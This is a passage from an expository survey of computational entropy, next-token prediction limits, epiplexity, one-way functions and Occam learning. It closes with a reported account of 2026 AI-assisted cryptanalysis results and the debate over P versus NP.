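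Russell Impagliazzo asked whether the two entropies can differ without a shared random string. *Computational Relative Entropy* (Meyer, Raza and colleagues, 2025) still cites only the separation that uses one. Wee showed that any separation for efficiently samplable sources requires one-way functions. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient compressor could compress every such source with equally likely outputs to within about $\log n$ bits of its entropy.

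The example shows that a small, fast program can recognize a source's output perfectly even though every fast next-token model has a loss of about one bit on each bit of $y$.

### The entropy that matches a next-token model's loss

HILL entropy gives a lower bound on log loss. If $X$ looks like a source $Y$ with $k$ bits of entropy, a fast model's loss must be about as high on $X$ as on $Y$, where it is at least $k$. But this bound can be far too low. If a source prints a million bits of generator output and then the generator's 128-bit seed, its HILL and Yao entropies are both 128, because the seed is enough to check or rebuild the whole file. A fast next-token model still has a log loss of about a million bits on this source.

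Next-bit pseudoentropy, which Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan introduced for their generator construction, takes the reading order into account. For each position $i$, keep the true earlier bits $X_{<i}$ and replace only the next bit $X_i$ with a substitute $Z_i$. The substitute may depend on the earlier bits, and no fast test that sees the earlier bits and one candidate for the next may tell $Z_i$ from $X_i$. The next-bit pseudoentropy is the largest total entropy that such substitutes can have:

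$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(Z_i \mid X_{<i}).$$

Suppose the earlier bits include $f(x)$ for a one-way permutation $f$, and the next bit is a hard-core bit of $x$ that the source flips 10% of the time. Given $f(x)$, the next bit has 0.47 bits of true entropy, but it contributes 1 bit to the pseudoentropy because a fast observer cannot distinguish it from a fair coin flip. The best fast predictor can only assign probability 50% to each value, so its excess loss is the difference, 0.53 bits.

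Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng proved that these two quantities always match. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) restates the theorem for a token $B$ that follows a context $A$ and is drawn from at most polynomially many possible tokens. Up to negligible terms, $B$ appears to have $k$ bits more entropy than it really has if and only if every efficient model of $B$ given $A$ has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least $k$ from the true distribution. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for whole sequences, with explicit error terms. Log loss is true entropy plus divergence, so the next-bit pseudoentropy is essentially the lowest log loss of any efficient next-token model. Mazor and colleagues conclude that next-bit pseudoentropy also equals,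 to within 2 bits, the shortest average length of an efficient code that preserves alphabetical order.

One half of the theorem is easy. If no fast test can distinguish $Z_i$ from $X_i$, a fast model has about the same loss on both, and its loss on $Z_i$ is at least the entropy of $Z_i$. For the other half, let $Q$ be the best fast model and let $Z_i$ be a sample from it. If a fast test could distinguish these samples from the real next bits, shifting $Q$'s probabilities slightly toward the outcomes the test favors would lower the loss, and $Q$ would not be the best model. A fast test can measure the log loss under $Q$, so this loss must be nearly the same on real bits as on $Q$'s samples, where it equals their entropy.

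This partly answers what a model contains if it predicts as well as its time allows. For each true beginning, it contains a distribution for the next token that no fast test can tell from the real one. (Hu and Vadhan's result requires the model to be somewhat larger than the tests it has to fool.) But the guarantee covers only one token at a time, after a true beginning. For example, the best fast model of the source that prints its seed last is close to a fair coin throughout. If it generates a whole file, a fast test will detect the fake by running $G$ on the final 128 bits.

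The order of the data affects next-bit pseudoentropy but not HILL or Yao entropy. When the seed comes first, the next-bit pseudoentropy of the same file is 128. As *Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2019) recounts, Vadhan and Zheng showed that for every one-way function $f$, the string $f(x)$ followed by $x$ has next-bit pseudoentropy above its real entropy. To see why when $f$ is a permutation, suppose a model's average loss on $x$ given $f(x)$ is $d$ bits. Sampling a continuation from the model then inverts $f$ with probability at least $2^{-d}$. If $d$ were only $c \log n$, that probability would be at least $1/n^c$, which is too high for a one-way function. In the opposite order, a fast model computes $f(x)$ from $x$ and has no excess loss. For generator output without the seed, Arnon and colleagues show that no fixed reading order helps.

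### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

None of these entropies measures how much a model has to contain. A long string of coin flips and an encrypted encyclopedia look equally random, and a fair-coin model is enough for both. An unencrypted encyclopedia is also partly unpredictable, but a good model of it must be large. Finzi and colleagues separate unpredictability from model content by counting the model's length along with its loss.

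Their models are programs that can do two things within $T(n)$ steps: sample a string of length $n$, and compute the probability of any given string. Let $|P|$ be the length of program $P$ in bits. The best program for data $X$ is

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\},$$

where the shortest program wins ties. Its length $S_T(X) = |P^\star|$ is the epiplexity of the data, and its expected log loss $H_T(X)$ is their time-bounded entropy.

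Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and adding this bias to a fair-coin program makes the program 20 bits longer. The longer program saves 0.53 bits per toss in encoding the results, so program and encoded results together are shorter from the 38th toss onward. With fewer tosses, the best program ignores the bias. In machine learning applications, $X$ is the whole data set, and Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to grow with its size because more data make finer patterns worth storing.

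For generator output, the log-loss bound for fast predictors puts the time-bounded entropy above $n - 2 - n\varepsilon$ bits, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the advantage of efficient tests. A fair-coin program has a total cost of $n$ plus a constant, so the best program has almost nothing left to spend on its own length. Finzi and colleagues therefore get

$$S_{\text{Poly}} \le c + n\varepsilon$$

for a constant $c$.

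The next table compares the measures on a million bits from each source, plus a 128-bit seed where the source also outputs one. It assumes that no fast test can distinguish the output of $G$ from random bits, that different seeds give different outputs, and that no program shorter than the code for $G$ models the last two sources as well as that code does.

| Source | Shannon entropy | HILL, metric and Yao entropy | Next-bit pseudoentropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
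|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | constant |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | constant |
| Generator output | 128 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | constant |
| Generator output, then seed | 128 | 128 | about 1,000,000 | 128 | length of the code for $G$ |
| Seed, then generator output | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | length of the code for $G$ |

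A deterministic program can therefore raise time-bounded entropy from 128 bits to about a million, although it can never raise Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues show that such a large increase requires a program that is hard to reverse. If a short, fast program can reverse the transformation, the sum of time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can rise by at most about the length of the reversing program.

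When the seed comes last, the time-bounded entropy is 128 bits even though every fast next-token model has a total loss of about a million bits. The definition requires a program to give the probability of a complete string, but not of each next bit given the earlier ones. A program that contains $G$ can do this by running $G$ on the seed at the end of the string and checking that the output matches the rest. Next-bit pseudoentropy is therefore the relevant bound for a language model that reads from left to right. Finzi and colleagues account for order by adding conditional time-bounded entropies. For a one-way permutation, they prove that the sum is larger when $f(x)$ is predicted before $x$ than in the opposite order, and that the difference grows faster than any multiple of $\log n$.

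### Sources with high epiplexity

A lot of hidden structure is not enough to give a source high epiplexity. Suppose a source has a fixed table of a million random bits, and the data are three million random look-ups, each giving a position and the bit found there. One program stores the table, which adds a million bits to its length. Another starts without the table and remembers each entry once it has appeared. It incurs one bit of loss on each new entry, and about 950,000 entries appear. The second program has the smaller total of program length and loss, and the program itself is very short, so the epiplexity is tiny.

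High epiplexity thus requires structure that a program cannot learn from the data as it predicts them. Finzi and colleagues use a pseudorandom function $F_K$ with an $m$-bit key. The source prints a random $m$-bit input $x$ followed by $F_K(x)$, which is more than four times as long as $x$. A program that stores the key is about $m$ bits long and has a loss of $m$ bits on $x$.

For nearly every key, the best program must be longer than $\log m$ bits. Any fixed program can give high probability to only a small share of all strings, so if it did well for a noticeable fraction of keys, checking its probabilities would be a fast way to tell $F_K$ from a random function. Each short program therefore does well for at most a negligible fraction of keys. There are only about $2m$ programs of up to $\log m$ bits, so together they also do well for only a negligible fraction.

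The bound is only logarithmic because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, and a "negligible" advantage is only guaranteed to be smaller than one over every polynomial. Under the stronger assumption that no fast test has an advantage above $2^{-\sqrt{m}}$, the same counting argument would rule out programs of nearly $\sqrt{m}$ bits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and doesn't establish the bound for any particular key. Finzi and colleagues concede that logarithmic growth is far below the power laws they observe for some natural data. The theorem doesn't determine the epiplexity of text or images, which they have only estimated.

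Epiplexity is presented as the structure that a bounded observer can extract from data, but these two examples fit that description poorly. A learner that sees the look-ups memorizes most of the table, although the epiplexity is tiny. A learner that sees examples of the pseudorandom function cannot efficiently find the key, yet the program that defines the epiplexity may contain the key. This is possible because the time limit applies to running the program, not to finding it, as in time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity.

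The split between entropy and epiplexity can also be unstable. With twenty million look-ups, practically every table entry appears, and the two programs give almost the same total description length. A few bits of overhead, which depend on the programming language, then determine whether the epiplexity is tiny or about a million bits, although the sum of entropy and epiplexity barely changes.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training curve

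Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods is prequential coding. The network encodes each new batch of data before training on it, and the receiver trains an identical copy as the data arrive. The total message contains enough information to reconstruct both the data and the final network. Subtracting the cost of encoding the same data with the final network $P_M$ leaves an estimate of the information in the network:

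$$\sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \log\frac{P_M(Z_i)}{P_i(Z_i)},$$

where $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on batch $Z_i$. This is roughly the area between the training curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 to 3 bits per token over the first 200,000 tokens and then stays at 3, the area is 700,000 bits. For coin flips the loss never falls, and for a constant string it falls almost at once, so both areas are small.

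The full procedure varies the network size and the amount of training data, then picks the combination with the smallest sum of estimated program length and loss within a fixed compute budget. Training takes about $6ND$ operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. Because the budget includes training, the estimate is closer than the formal definition to what a learner can extract.

The subtraction is not rigorous, however. Both terms are only upper bounds on the true description lengths, so their difference need not be an upper bound on the true difference. The subtraction also relies on symmetry of information, the rule that describing two objects together takes as many bits as describing one and then the other given the first. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, note that this rule fails in general once programs have a time limit.

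The other method, requential coding, avoids these problems. A student network trains on tokens sampled from a teacher network, and the sender needs about as many bits per step as the divergence between teacher and student. This produces an actual program for the student with a known running time, but it usually takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding. On the data sets that Finzi and colleagues compared, the prequential estimates were typically several times larger than the requential ones, though the two methods ranked similar data sets in much the same order.

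Both methods detect only the structure that a network learns in training. If a data set consists of seeds, each followed by its generator output, the best program contains $G$ and has no loss after the seed. But if the network never learns to compute $G$, its training curve stays flat and the estimate is close to zero, as it would be for coin flips.

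## One-way functions as the dividing line

The limits on prediction described so far depend on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. If one-way functions don't exist, these limits disappear, and for every source that an efficient program can sample, an efficient predictor could bring its expected log loss very close to the entropy. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed this in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly at Random* (1990), using a method called universal extrapolation.

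### Predicting by recovering a seed

Let $D$ be an efficient program that turns a random seed into a string of $n$ bits. A predictor that knows $D$ and has seen the first $i$ bits can proceed as follows:

1. Pick a seed at random from all those for which the output of $D$ begins with the bits seen so far.
2. Run $D$ on this seed and record the bit in position $i+1$.
3. Do this $k$ times. If $a$ of the recorded bits are ones, give 1 a probability of $(a+1)/(k+2)$.

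If 12 seeds fit the bits so far and 9 of them continue with a 1, the true probability of a 1 is 75%, and each run records a 1 with that probability. The extra 1 and 2 in the formula keep the predictor from assigning zero probability to any outcome, which would make its loss infinite if that outcome occurred.

Step 1 is the hard one. Without one-way functions, a fast algorithm can find some seed that fits, but it might always return the smallest one, which would bias the recorded bits. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) recounts a result by Impagliazzo and Michael Luby that solves this problem. They showed that if one-way functions don't exist, every efficiently computable function has a fast inverter that picks almost uniformly among the inputs that could have produced a given output.

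The proof uses hashing. Suppose about $2^m$ seeds fit the first $i$ bits of output. The function that maps a seed to its first $i$ output bits and an $m$-bit hash of the seed is also easy to compute, so a fast algorithm can invert it. Only about one fitting seed has any given hash, so inverting the function at a random hash value gives a nearly random fitting seed. Since $m$ is unknown, the predictor can start with long hashes and shorten them until an inversion succeeds.

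Two errors remain, one from using only $k$ samples and one from the inverter. Let $\delta$ be the average statistical distance between the inverter's choice and a truly random fitting seed, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. The predictor never loses more than $\log(k+2)$ on a single bit, so its total expected loss is at most

$$H(P) + \frac{1.45\,n}{k+1} + n k\,\delta \log(k+2).$$

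For a million bits and a million samples per bit, the middle term is below 1.5 bits. The last term is about 0.2 bits if $\delta = 10^{-14}$.

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states that this kind of inversion is possible for every efficient sampler, with an error below any chosen $1/p(n)$, if and only if one-way functions do not exist. The guarantee covers infinitely many lengths $n$ but perhaps not all, because a function fails to be one-way if some algorithm inverts it at infinitely many lengths. *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026) uses a quantum version, in which a quantum algorithm can extrapolate if no classical function resists quantum inversion.

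Take the source that prints a million bits of $G(s)$ and then the 128-bit seed $s$. If one-way functions did not exist, the inverter would find the seed from the first few hundred bits, and the predictor's total loss would be about 130 bits instead of about a million.

### Sources the predictor does not know

The word "universal" means that the predictor does not need to know $D$. It extrapolates a mixture, which is a single source that picks a random program, with probability about $2^{-d}$ for each program of $d$ bits, and runs it within a time limit. The predictor does well on every source in the mixture. Not knowing a source's $d$-bit program adds at most about $d$ bits to the total loss.

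But the inverter's error is small only on average over the mixture. A source with a 20-bit program makes up about a millionth of the mixture, so the error on that source could be a million times the average. A smaller $\delta$ compensates for this when the program is short, but the work required grows exponentially with the program's length.

Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, turned extrapolation into general learning algorithms for a world without one-way functions. An earlier method by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum could predict a source with a hidden, changing state, but only if the learner knew the program behind it. Hirahara and Nanashima removed that requirement. They also cover agnostic learning, where the labels need not follow any rule in the class and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in that class.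 Their running time is exponential in computational depth, the difference in length between a string's shortest fast description and its shortest description with no time limit.

These learners succeed on typical rules drawn by an efficient process, while Valiant's definition requires success on every rule in the class. In this average-case setting, Hirahara and Nanashima found that several learning tasks that seem to differ in difficulty are equivalent. If a fast algorithm can predict typical functions on uniformly random inputs slightly better than chance, even if it relies on querying the function at inputs of its choice, then fast agnostic learning is also possible.

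*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) shows that the same dividing line holds for infinite sequences. It compares two rates for a sequence. The first is how well an efficient gambler can bet on it, which corresponds to log loss per bit, and the second is the length per bit of the shortest fast program that outputs it. If one-way functions exist, some efficiently samplable source almost always produces sequences for which the two rates differ by a fixed amount. Conversely, if such a source exists, so do one-way functions that are secure at infinitely many input lengths.

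### Finding the shortest fast program

Liu and Pass found that one-way functions also determine whether ideal compression is feasible. For an $n$-bit string $x$, $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps. For any polynomial $t(n)$ somewhat larger than $n$, one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial $p$, every efficient algorithm gets $K^t(x)$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings, for all large enough $n$.

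A small fraction is the most one could ask for, because nearly all strings are almost incompressible and an algorithm that always answers "$n$" is therefore usually close.

An inverter for the following function $f$ would make $K^t$ easy to compute. The function takes a length $\ell$ and a program of $\ell$ bits, runs the program for $t(n)$ steps, and outputs $\ell$ and whatever the program printed. Given a random string $z$, we can run the inverter on $(\ell, z)$ for each possible length $\ell$, check the programs it returns by running them, and keep the shortest one that prints $z$.

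The inverter is only guaranteed to work on typical outputs of $f$, which are distributed differently from random strings. But for some constant $c$, every $z$ has a program of at most $n+c$ bits that contains $z$ and prints it, so a random input to $f$ specifies the shortest program for $z$ with probability at least $2^{-(n+c)}/(n+c)$. A uniformly random string equals $z$ with probability $2^{-n}$, so switching to random strings raises the inverter's failure rate by a factor of at most $(n+c)2^c$, which is polynomial.

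In the other direction, the idea is to use a generator's outputs as strings with unexpectedly short programs. An algorithm that computed $K^t$ would tell them from coin flips. However, a generator with a 128-bit seed produces so few of all million-bit strings that an algorithm could be wrong on every output and still be right on almost all strings. Liu and Pass solved this with a generator that adds only about $\log n$ bits to its seed and whose outputs keep nearly full entropy. These outputs make up at least an inverse-polynomial fraction of all strings, so an algorithm with a low enough error rate must get many of them right.

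An ideal compressor would return the shortest fast program for its input. If one-way functions exist, no efficient compressor can do this, even if it is allowed to fail on a small enough fraction of random strings. If they don't exist, the inverter returns the program itself, so ideal compression becomes feasible for nearly all random strings, at infinitely many lengths. Practical compressors look only for particular kinds of pattern, and their output isn't guaranteed to be the shortest.

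### Five possible worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what mathematicians have proved. The worlds differ in how hard it is to solve NP problems, which are problems whose solutions a fast program can check.

| World | NP problems | One-way functions | Fast near-optimal prediction of samplable sources |
|---|---|---|---|
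| Algorithmica | all easy (P = NP, or nearly) | none | possible |
| Heuristica | hard in rare cases, easy on average | none | possible |
| Pessiland | hard on average | none | possible |
| Minicrypt | hard on average | exist | impossible for some sources |
| Cryptomania | hard on average, with public-key encryption | exist | impossible for some sources |

Pessiland shows why P versus NP is not the dividing line for prediction. Typical puzzles there are hard to solve, but nobody can efficiently make a hard puzzle together with its solution. A samplable source computes its output from a seed, so it makes both the puzzle "which seed produced this output?" and its solution. A predictor in Pessiland can therefore typically solve that puzzle.

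Minicrypt and Cryptomania differ in whether two strangers can agree on a secret over a public line. According to Monroe's *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026), Ball and colleagues characterize both this ability and one-way functions by the hardness of a single interactive problem, with different parameters. The difference doesn't matter for prediction, because one-way functions alone are enough to produce sources that look random.

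We also can't infer which world we live in from strong AI performance on real problems. One-way functions require only that some functions are hard to invert, so they are compatible with excellent predictors for text and most other useful data. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses "Optiland" for a situation with both the practical benefits of P = NP and working cryptography. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he counts AI-written proofs as progress toward it.

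### P versus NP and the evidence for one-way functions

As of December 2026, P versus NP is open. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released in October brings it closer to a solution. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that Scott Aaronson now feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". A proof of P = NP would mean that one-way functions do not exist, but a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that they do, because Heuristica and Pessiland would remain possible.

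People believe one-way functions exist largely because decades of attempts to invert the candidates have failed. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch gives a better reason for believing P ≠ NP: a fast algorithm for one problem, satisfiability, would solve every problem in NP. Levin's universal function plays a similar role for one-way functions. It treats part of its input as a program and runs it on the rest for a limited time. A random input contains any given short program with constant probability, so the function is hard to invert at least some of the time if any one-way function exists. A fast inverter for it would therefore rule out every candidate, not just a single scheme.

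### Attacks on particular schemes in 2026

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Unusually, it starts with a highly structured lattice and hides it with a transformation (Leiden University, 2026). Anthropic's model found a symmetry in this lattice that cuts the work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ steps, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack still takes exponential time and applies only to HAWK.

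Anthropic also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for data encrypted with a shared key. AES is closer to the generators discussed earlier, since a cipher like it can serve as one. The attack covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds, so it does not affect full AES, and it needs the encryptions of $2^{105}$ chosen messages.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26, 2026 is more general, but it concerns a running time. Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed in 1999 that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions with three variables each, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

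$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

for $m$ conditions. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, but only just. Even with the hidden constant set to 1, it doesn't fall to $n/2$ until $n$ reaches $2^{256}$. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. Anthropic published a proof as well, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a third, 18 pages long, by Mazor and Pass.

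The new algorithm rules out the strongest security claims for some candidate one-way functions. If each output bit of a function depends on only a fixed number of input bits, inverting the function is a satisfiability problem with one variable per input bit, so the algorithm inverts it in fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps for every $c > 0$ once $n$ is large enough. Such functions could still be one-way, because the definition only excludes polynomial-time inverters and this bound is far above polynomial. The result also does not extend to all of NP. Subset Sum, which asks for numbers in a list that add up to a target, is another source of candidate one-way functions. The best result for it in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) takes $2^{0.49n}$ steps, compared with about $2^{0.5n}$ for the older method. For 1,000 numbers, this reduces $2^{500}$ steps by a factor of about a thousand.

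### Lattices, official warnings and rumors

At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. An outside review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), gives the algorithm's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ when the number of structured components is fixed and their size $n$ grows. This is much less than exponential but more than any polynomial. Against the US encryption standards built on such lattices, the attack is slower than older ones, and even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) notes that the standards use components of size 256 to 1,024, while the attack gains its advantage only at extremely large sizes. Anthropic found no better classical attack on mainstream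 lattice schemes and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Its guidance leaves the lattice standards unchanged and, as a stopgap, accepts 3,072-bit keys for RSA, an older encryption method that depends on the difficulty of factoring. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes further than the announcement, which identified no broken system. The warning concerns particular systems and does not suggest a general method for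 inverting functions.

Basu and Sabin also report rumors of stronger unpublished results. They quote Aaronson, who cites several sources, as "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back cryptographic "bombshells". No company has published a practical break of RSA or any other widely used encryption. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) sees reason for doubt because the recent AI successes include proofs of statements that most mathematicians already believed, whereas an attack needs a new idea.

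Cook also points out that public-key schemes such as RSA have a lot of mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit, while AES and common hash functions have much less. If every public-key scheme were broken but AES and these hash functions remained secure, we might be living in Minicrypt, and the limits on prediction would still hold.

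## When efficient learning is the same as compression

If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can reliably find the shortest fast program for a string. But a learner doesn't need the shortest one. In Valiant's setting, where a hidden rule labels examples 0 or 1, any hypothesis that fits the labels and is much shorter than the list of them is good enough. For many classes of rules, efficient learning is possible exactly when an efficient algorithm can find such a hypothesis.

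### The Occam bound

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a fast method for finding nearly shortest consistent hypotheses is also a fast learning algorithm. The proof uses the earlier bound for finite classes, which adds up the probabilities that each bad hypothesis fits the sample. There are at most $2^\ell$ hypotheses of $\ell$ bits, so it is enough to have

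$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ell \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For a 1,000-bit hypothesis, 5% error and 99% confidence, the bound is 13,955 examples. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% adds only 184. The learner may choose its hypothesis after seeing the data, because the bound covers all the short hypotheses at once.

The hypothesis may grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. An Occam algorithm is an efficient algorithm that outputs a consistent hypothesis of at most $p \cdot m^\beta$ bits, where $\beta < 1$ and $p$ is a polynomial in the input length and the size of the hidden rule. Since $m$ eventually outgrows $m^\beta$, some polynomial number of examples always satisfies the bound. At 5% error, the list of labels has to be about 14 times as long as the hypothesis. If the hypothesis has $50\sqrt{m}$ bits, about 481,000 examples are enough, and the hypothesis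 then has about 34,700 bits.

This works for linear threshold rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. Goldberg and colleagues point out that linear programming takes polynomial time to find weights that fit the sample. There are at most $2^{n^2}$ such rules on $n$ binary features, so for 100 features the bound is about 139,000 examples.

### Turning a learner into a compressor

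A PAC learner has to work for every distribution of examples, so we can run it on a sample we already have by drawing examples from that sample at random. If the sample has $m$ examples and we ask for an error below $1/m$, the resulting hypothesis must fit all of them.

But this hypothesis may be too long to compress the labels. Suppose a learner's hypothesis has $1{,}000/\varepsilon$ bits, where $\varepsilon$ is its error. With a million examples, an error below one in a million needs more than a billion bits, over a thousand times as many as the labels.

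Board and Pitt avoided this in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1992) by tolerating some errors and listing them as exceptions. If each input has 100 bits, the hypothesis and its exceptions take about

$$\frac{1{,}000}{\varepsilon} + 100\,\varepsilon m$$

bits. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ makes the two terms equal, for a total of about $632\sqrt{m}$. That is 632,000 bits for a million labels and 6.3 million bits for 100 million labels.

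The exceptions have to become part of the hypothesis, so Board and Pitt required the class to be closed under exception lists. This means that a fast algorithm can change a rule's answers on a few given inputs and express the result as another rule in the class that isn't much longer. Decision trees have this property because extending an input's branch with tests of the remaining features lets the answer change on that input alone. Conjunctions don't, since a conjunction with one exception is usually no longer a conjunction. The condition isn't needed if the learning algorithm may output any fast program, because the program can contain the list.

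In Board and Pitt's version, the hypothesis could get longer as the required confidence rose. Keinath-Esmail removed this dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023). When the sample is fixed, we can avoid it by running the learner at 50% confidence, counting its errors on the sample, and trying again if there are too many.

Robert Schapire's boosting theorem gives a shorter hypothesis for large samples. Boosting combines many mediocre hypotheses into an accurate one. Suppose that, however the examples are weighted, a learner can find a hypothesis that is right on at least 60% of the total weight. Boosting first gives every example weight 1 and runs the learner. After each round, it multiplies by 2/3 the weight of each example the new hypothesis got right, so that the examples earlier hypotheses got wrong count for more in later rounds. After $T$ rounds, it takes a majority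 vote of the $T$ hypotheses.

Each round reduces the total weight to at most $0.4 + 0.6 \cdot \tfrac23 = 0.8$ of what it was. If the vote is wrong on an example, at most half of the hypotheses were right on it, so its weight is still at least $(2/3)^{T/2}$. The number of such examples is therefore at most

$$m\left(\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{2/3}}\right)^T \approx m \cdot 0.98^T.$$

For a million examples this falls below 1 after 677 rounds, and the vote then fits the entire sample. For 100 million examples it takes 903 rounds. The learner from the previous example needs 2,500 bits per hypothesis at 40% error, so the vote takes 1.7 million bits for the smaller sample and 2.3 million for the larger. This is longer than the exception list for a million labels but much shorter for 100 million, because the length of the vote grows only with $\log m$.

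### A 128-bit key that no fast learner can find

Since an Occam algorithm is also an efficient learner, a class that cannot be learned efficiently has no Occam algorithm, even when short consistent hypotheses exist. For example, suppose a pseudorandom function outputs one bit and has public code and a secret 128-bit key. Because the code is public, the key alone is a 128-bit hypothesis. By the Occam bound, 1,867 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that any key that fits them has at most 5% error. If wrong keys behave like random functions, each one fits $m$ labels with probability $2^{-m}$, and 135 examples are enough to single out the right key.

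With unlimited time, a learner could find the key by trying all $2^{128}$ possibilities. An efficient algorithm cannot find the key or any other hypothesis much shorter than the labels. As with generator output, finding one would distinguish the labels from random ones, because at most a fraction $2^{-99}$ of all possible lists of 1,867 labels have a hypothesis that saves 100 bits.

More data would not help, because an efficient learner's advantage on new inputs stays negligible after any polynomial number of examples.

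### Keeping examples instead of bits

Some classes contain infinitely many rules, so no fixed number of bits can describe them all, but a few labeled examples are sometimes enough to determine a rule that fits the rest. Suppose the hidden rule labels a point in the plane 1 if it lies inside a particular upright rectangle and 0 otherwise. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest examples labeled 1 determine the smallest upright rectangle that contains every example labeled 1. This rectangle lies inside the hidden one, so it contains no example labeled 0.

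In a sample compression scheme, a compressor keeps at most $k$ of the labeled examples and may add $b$ bits of side information. A reconstructor receives only these and must produce a hypothesis that fits the whole sample, including the examples the compressor discarded. The limits $k$ and $b$ cannot depend on the sample's size.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced these schemes in 1986 and proved that they lead to accurate predictions. The proof resembles that of the Occam bound, except that the hypothesis depends on the kept examples, so only the others count as independent evidence. Adding up over every choice of kept examples and side information gives

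$$\Pr[\text{error} > \varepsilon] \le 2^b \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} (1-\varepsilon)^{m-i}.$$

For rectangles, with $k=4$ and $b=0$, 520 examples are enough for 5% error at 99% confidence.

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every learnable class has such a scheme. The answer involves the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rectangles have VC dimension 4, because they can label four points arranged in a diamond in every way, but any rectangle that contains the outermost four of five points also contains the fifth. If we ignore running time, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

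A class with $2^{128}$ functions has VC dimension at most 128, because labeling $d$ points in every possible way takes $2^d$ functions. It also has a compression scheme that keeps at most 128 examples. The compressor predicts each label in the sample by a majority vote of the functions that fit the examples kept so far. If the vote is wrong on some example, the compressor keeps that example, which eliminates at least half of the remaining functions. After at most 128 such steps, the vote is right on the entire sample, and the reconstructor can repeat it using only the kept examples.

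For a pseudorandom function, though, taking this vote by brute force means checking $2^{128}$ keys. Goldberg and colleagues note that a sample compression scheme gives an efficient learner if compression, reconstruction and evaluation of the hypothesis are all efficient. Since pseudorandom functions can't be learned efficiently, no scheme for them can meet all three conditions.

### The sample compression conjecture

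In *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Floyd and Warmuth (1995) found compression schemes of size $d$ for "maximum" classes, which have as many distinct labelings as their VC dimension $d$ allows. They asked whether every class has a scheme of size $O(d)$, meaning at most a constant times $d$. The conjecture that it does is still open.

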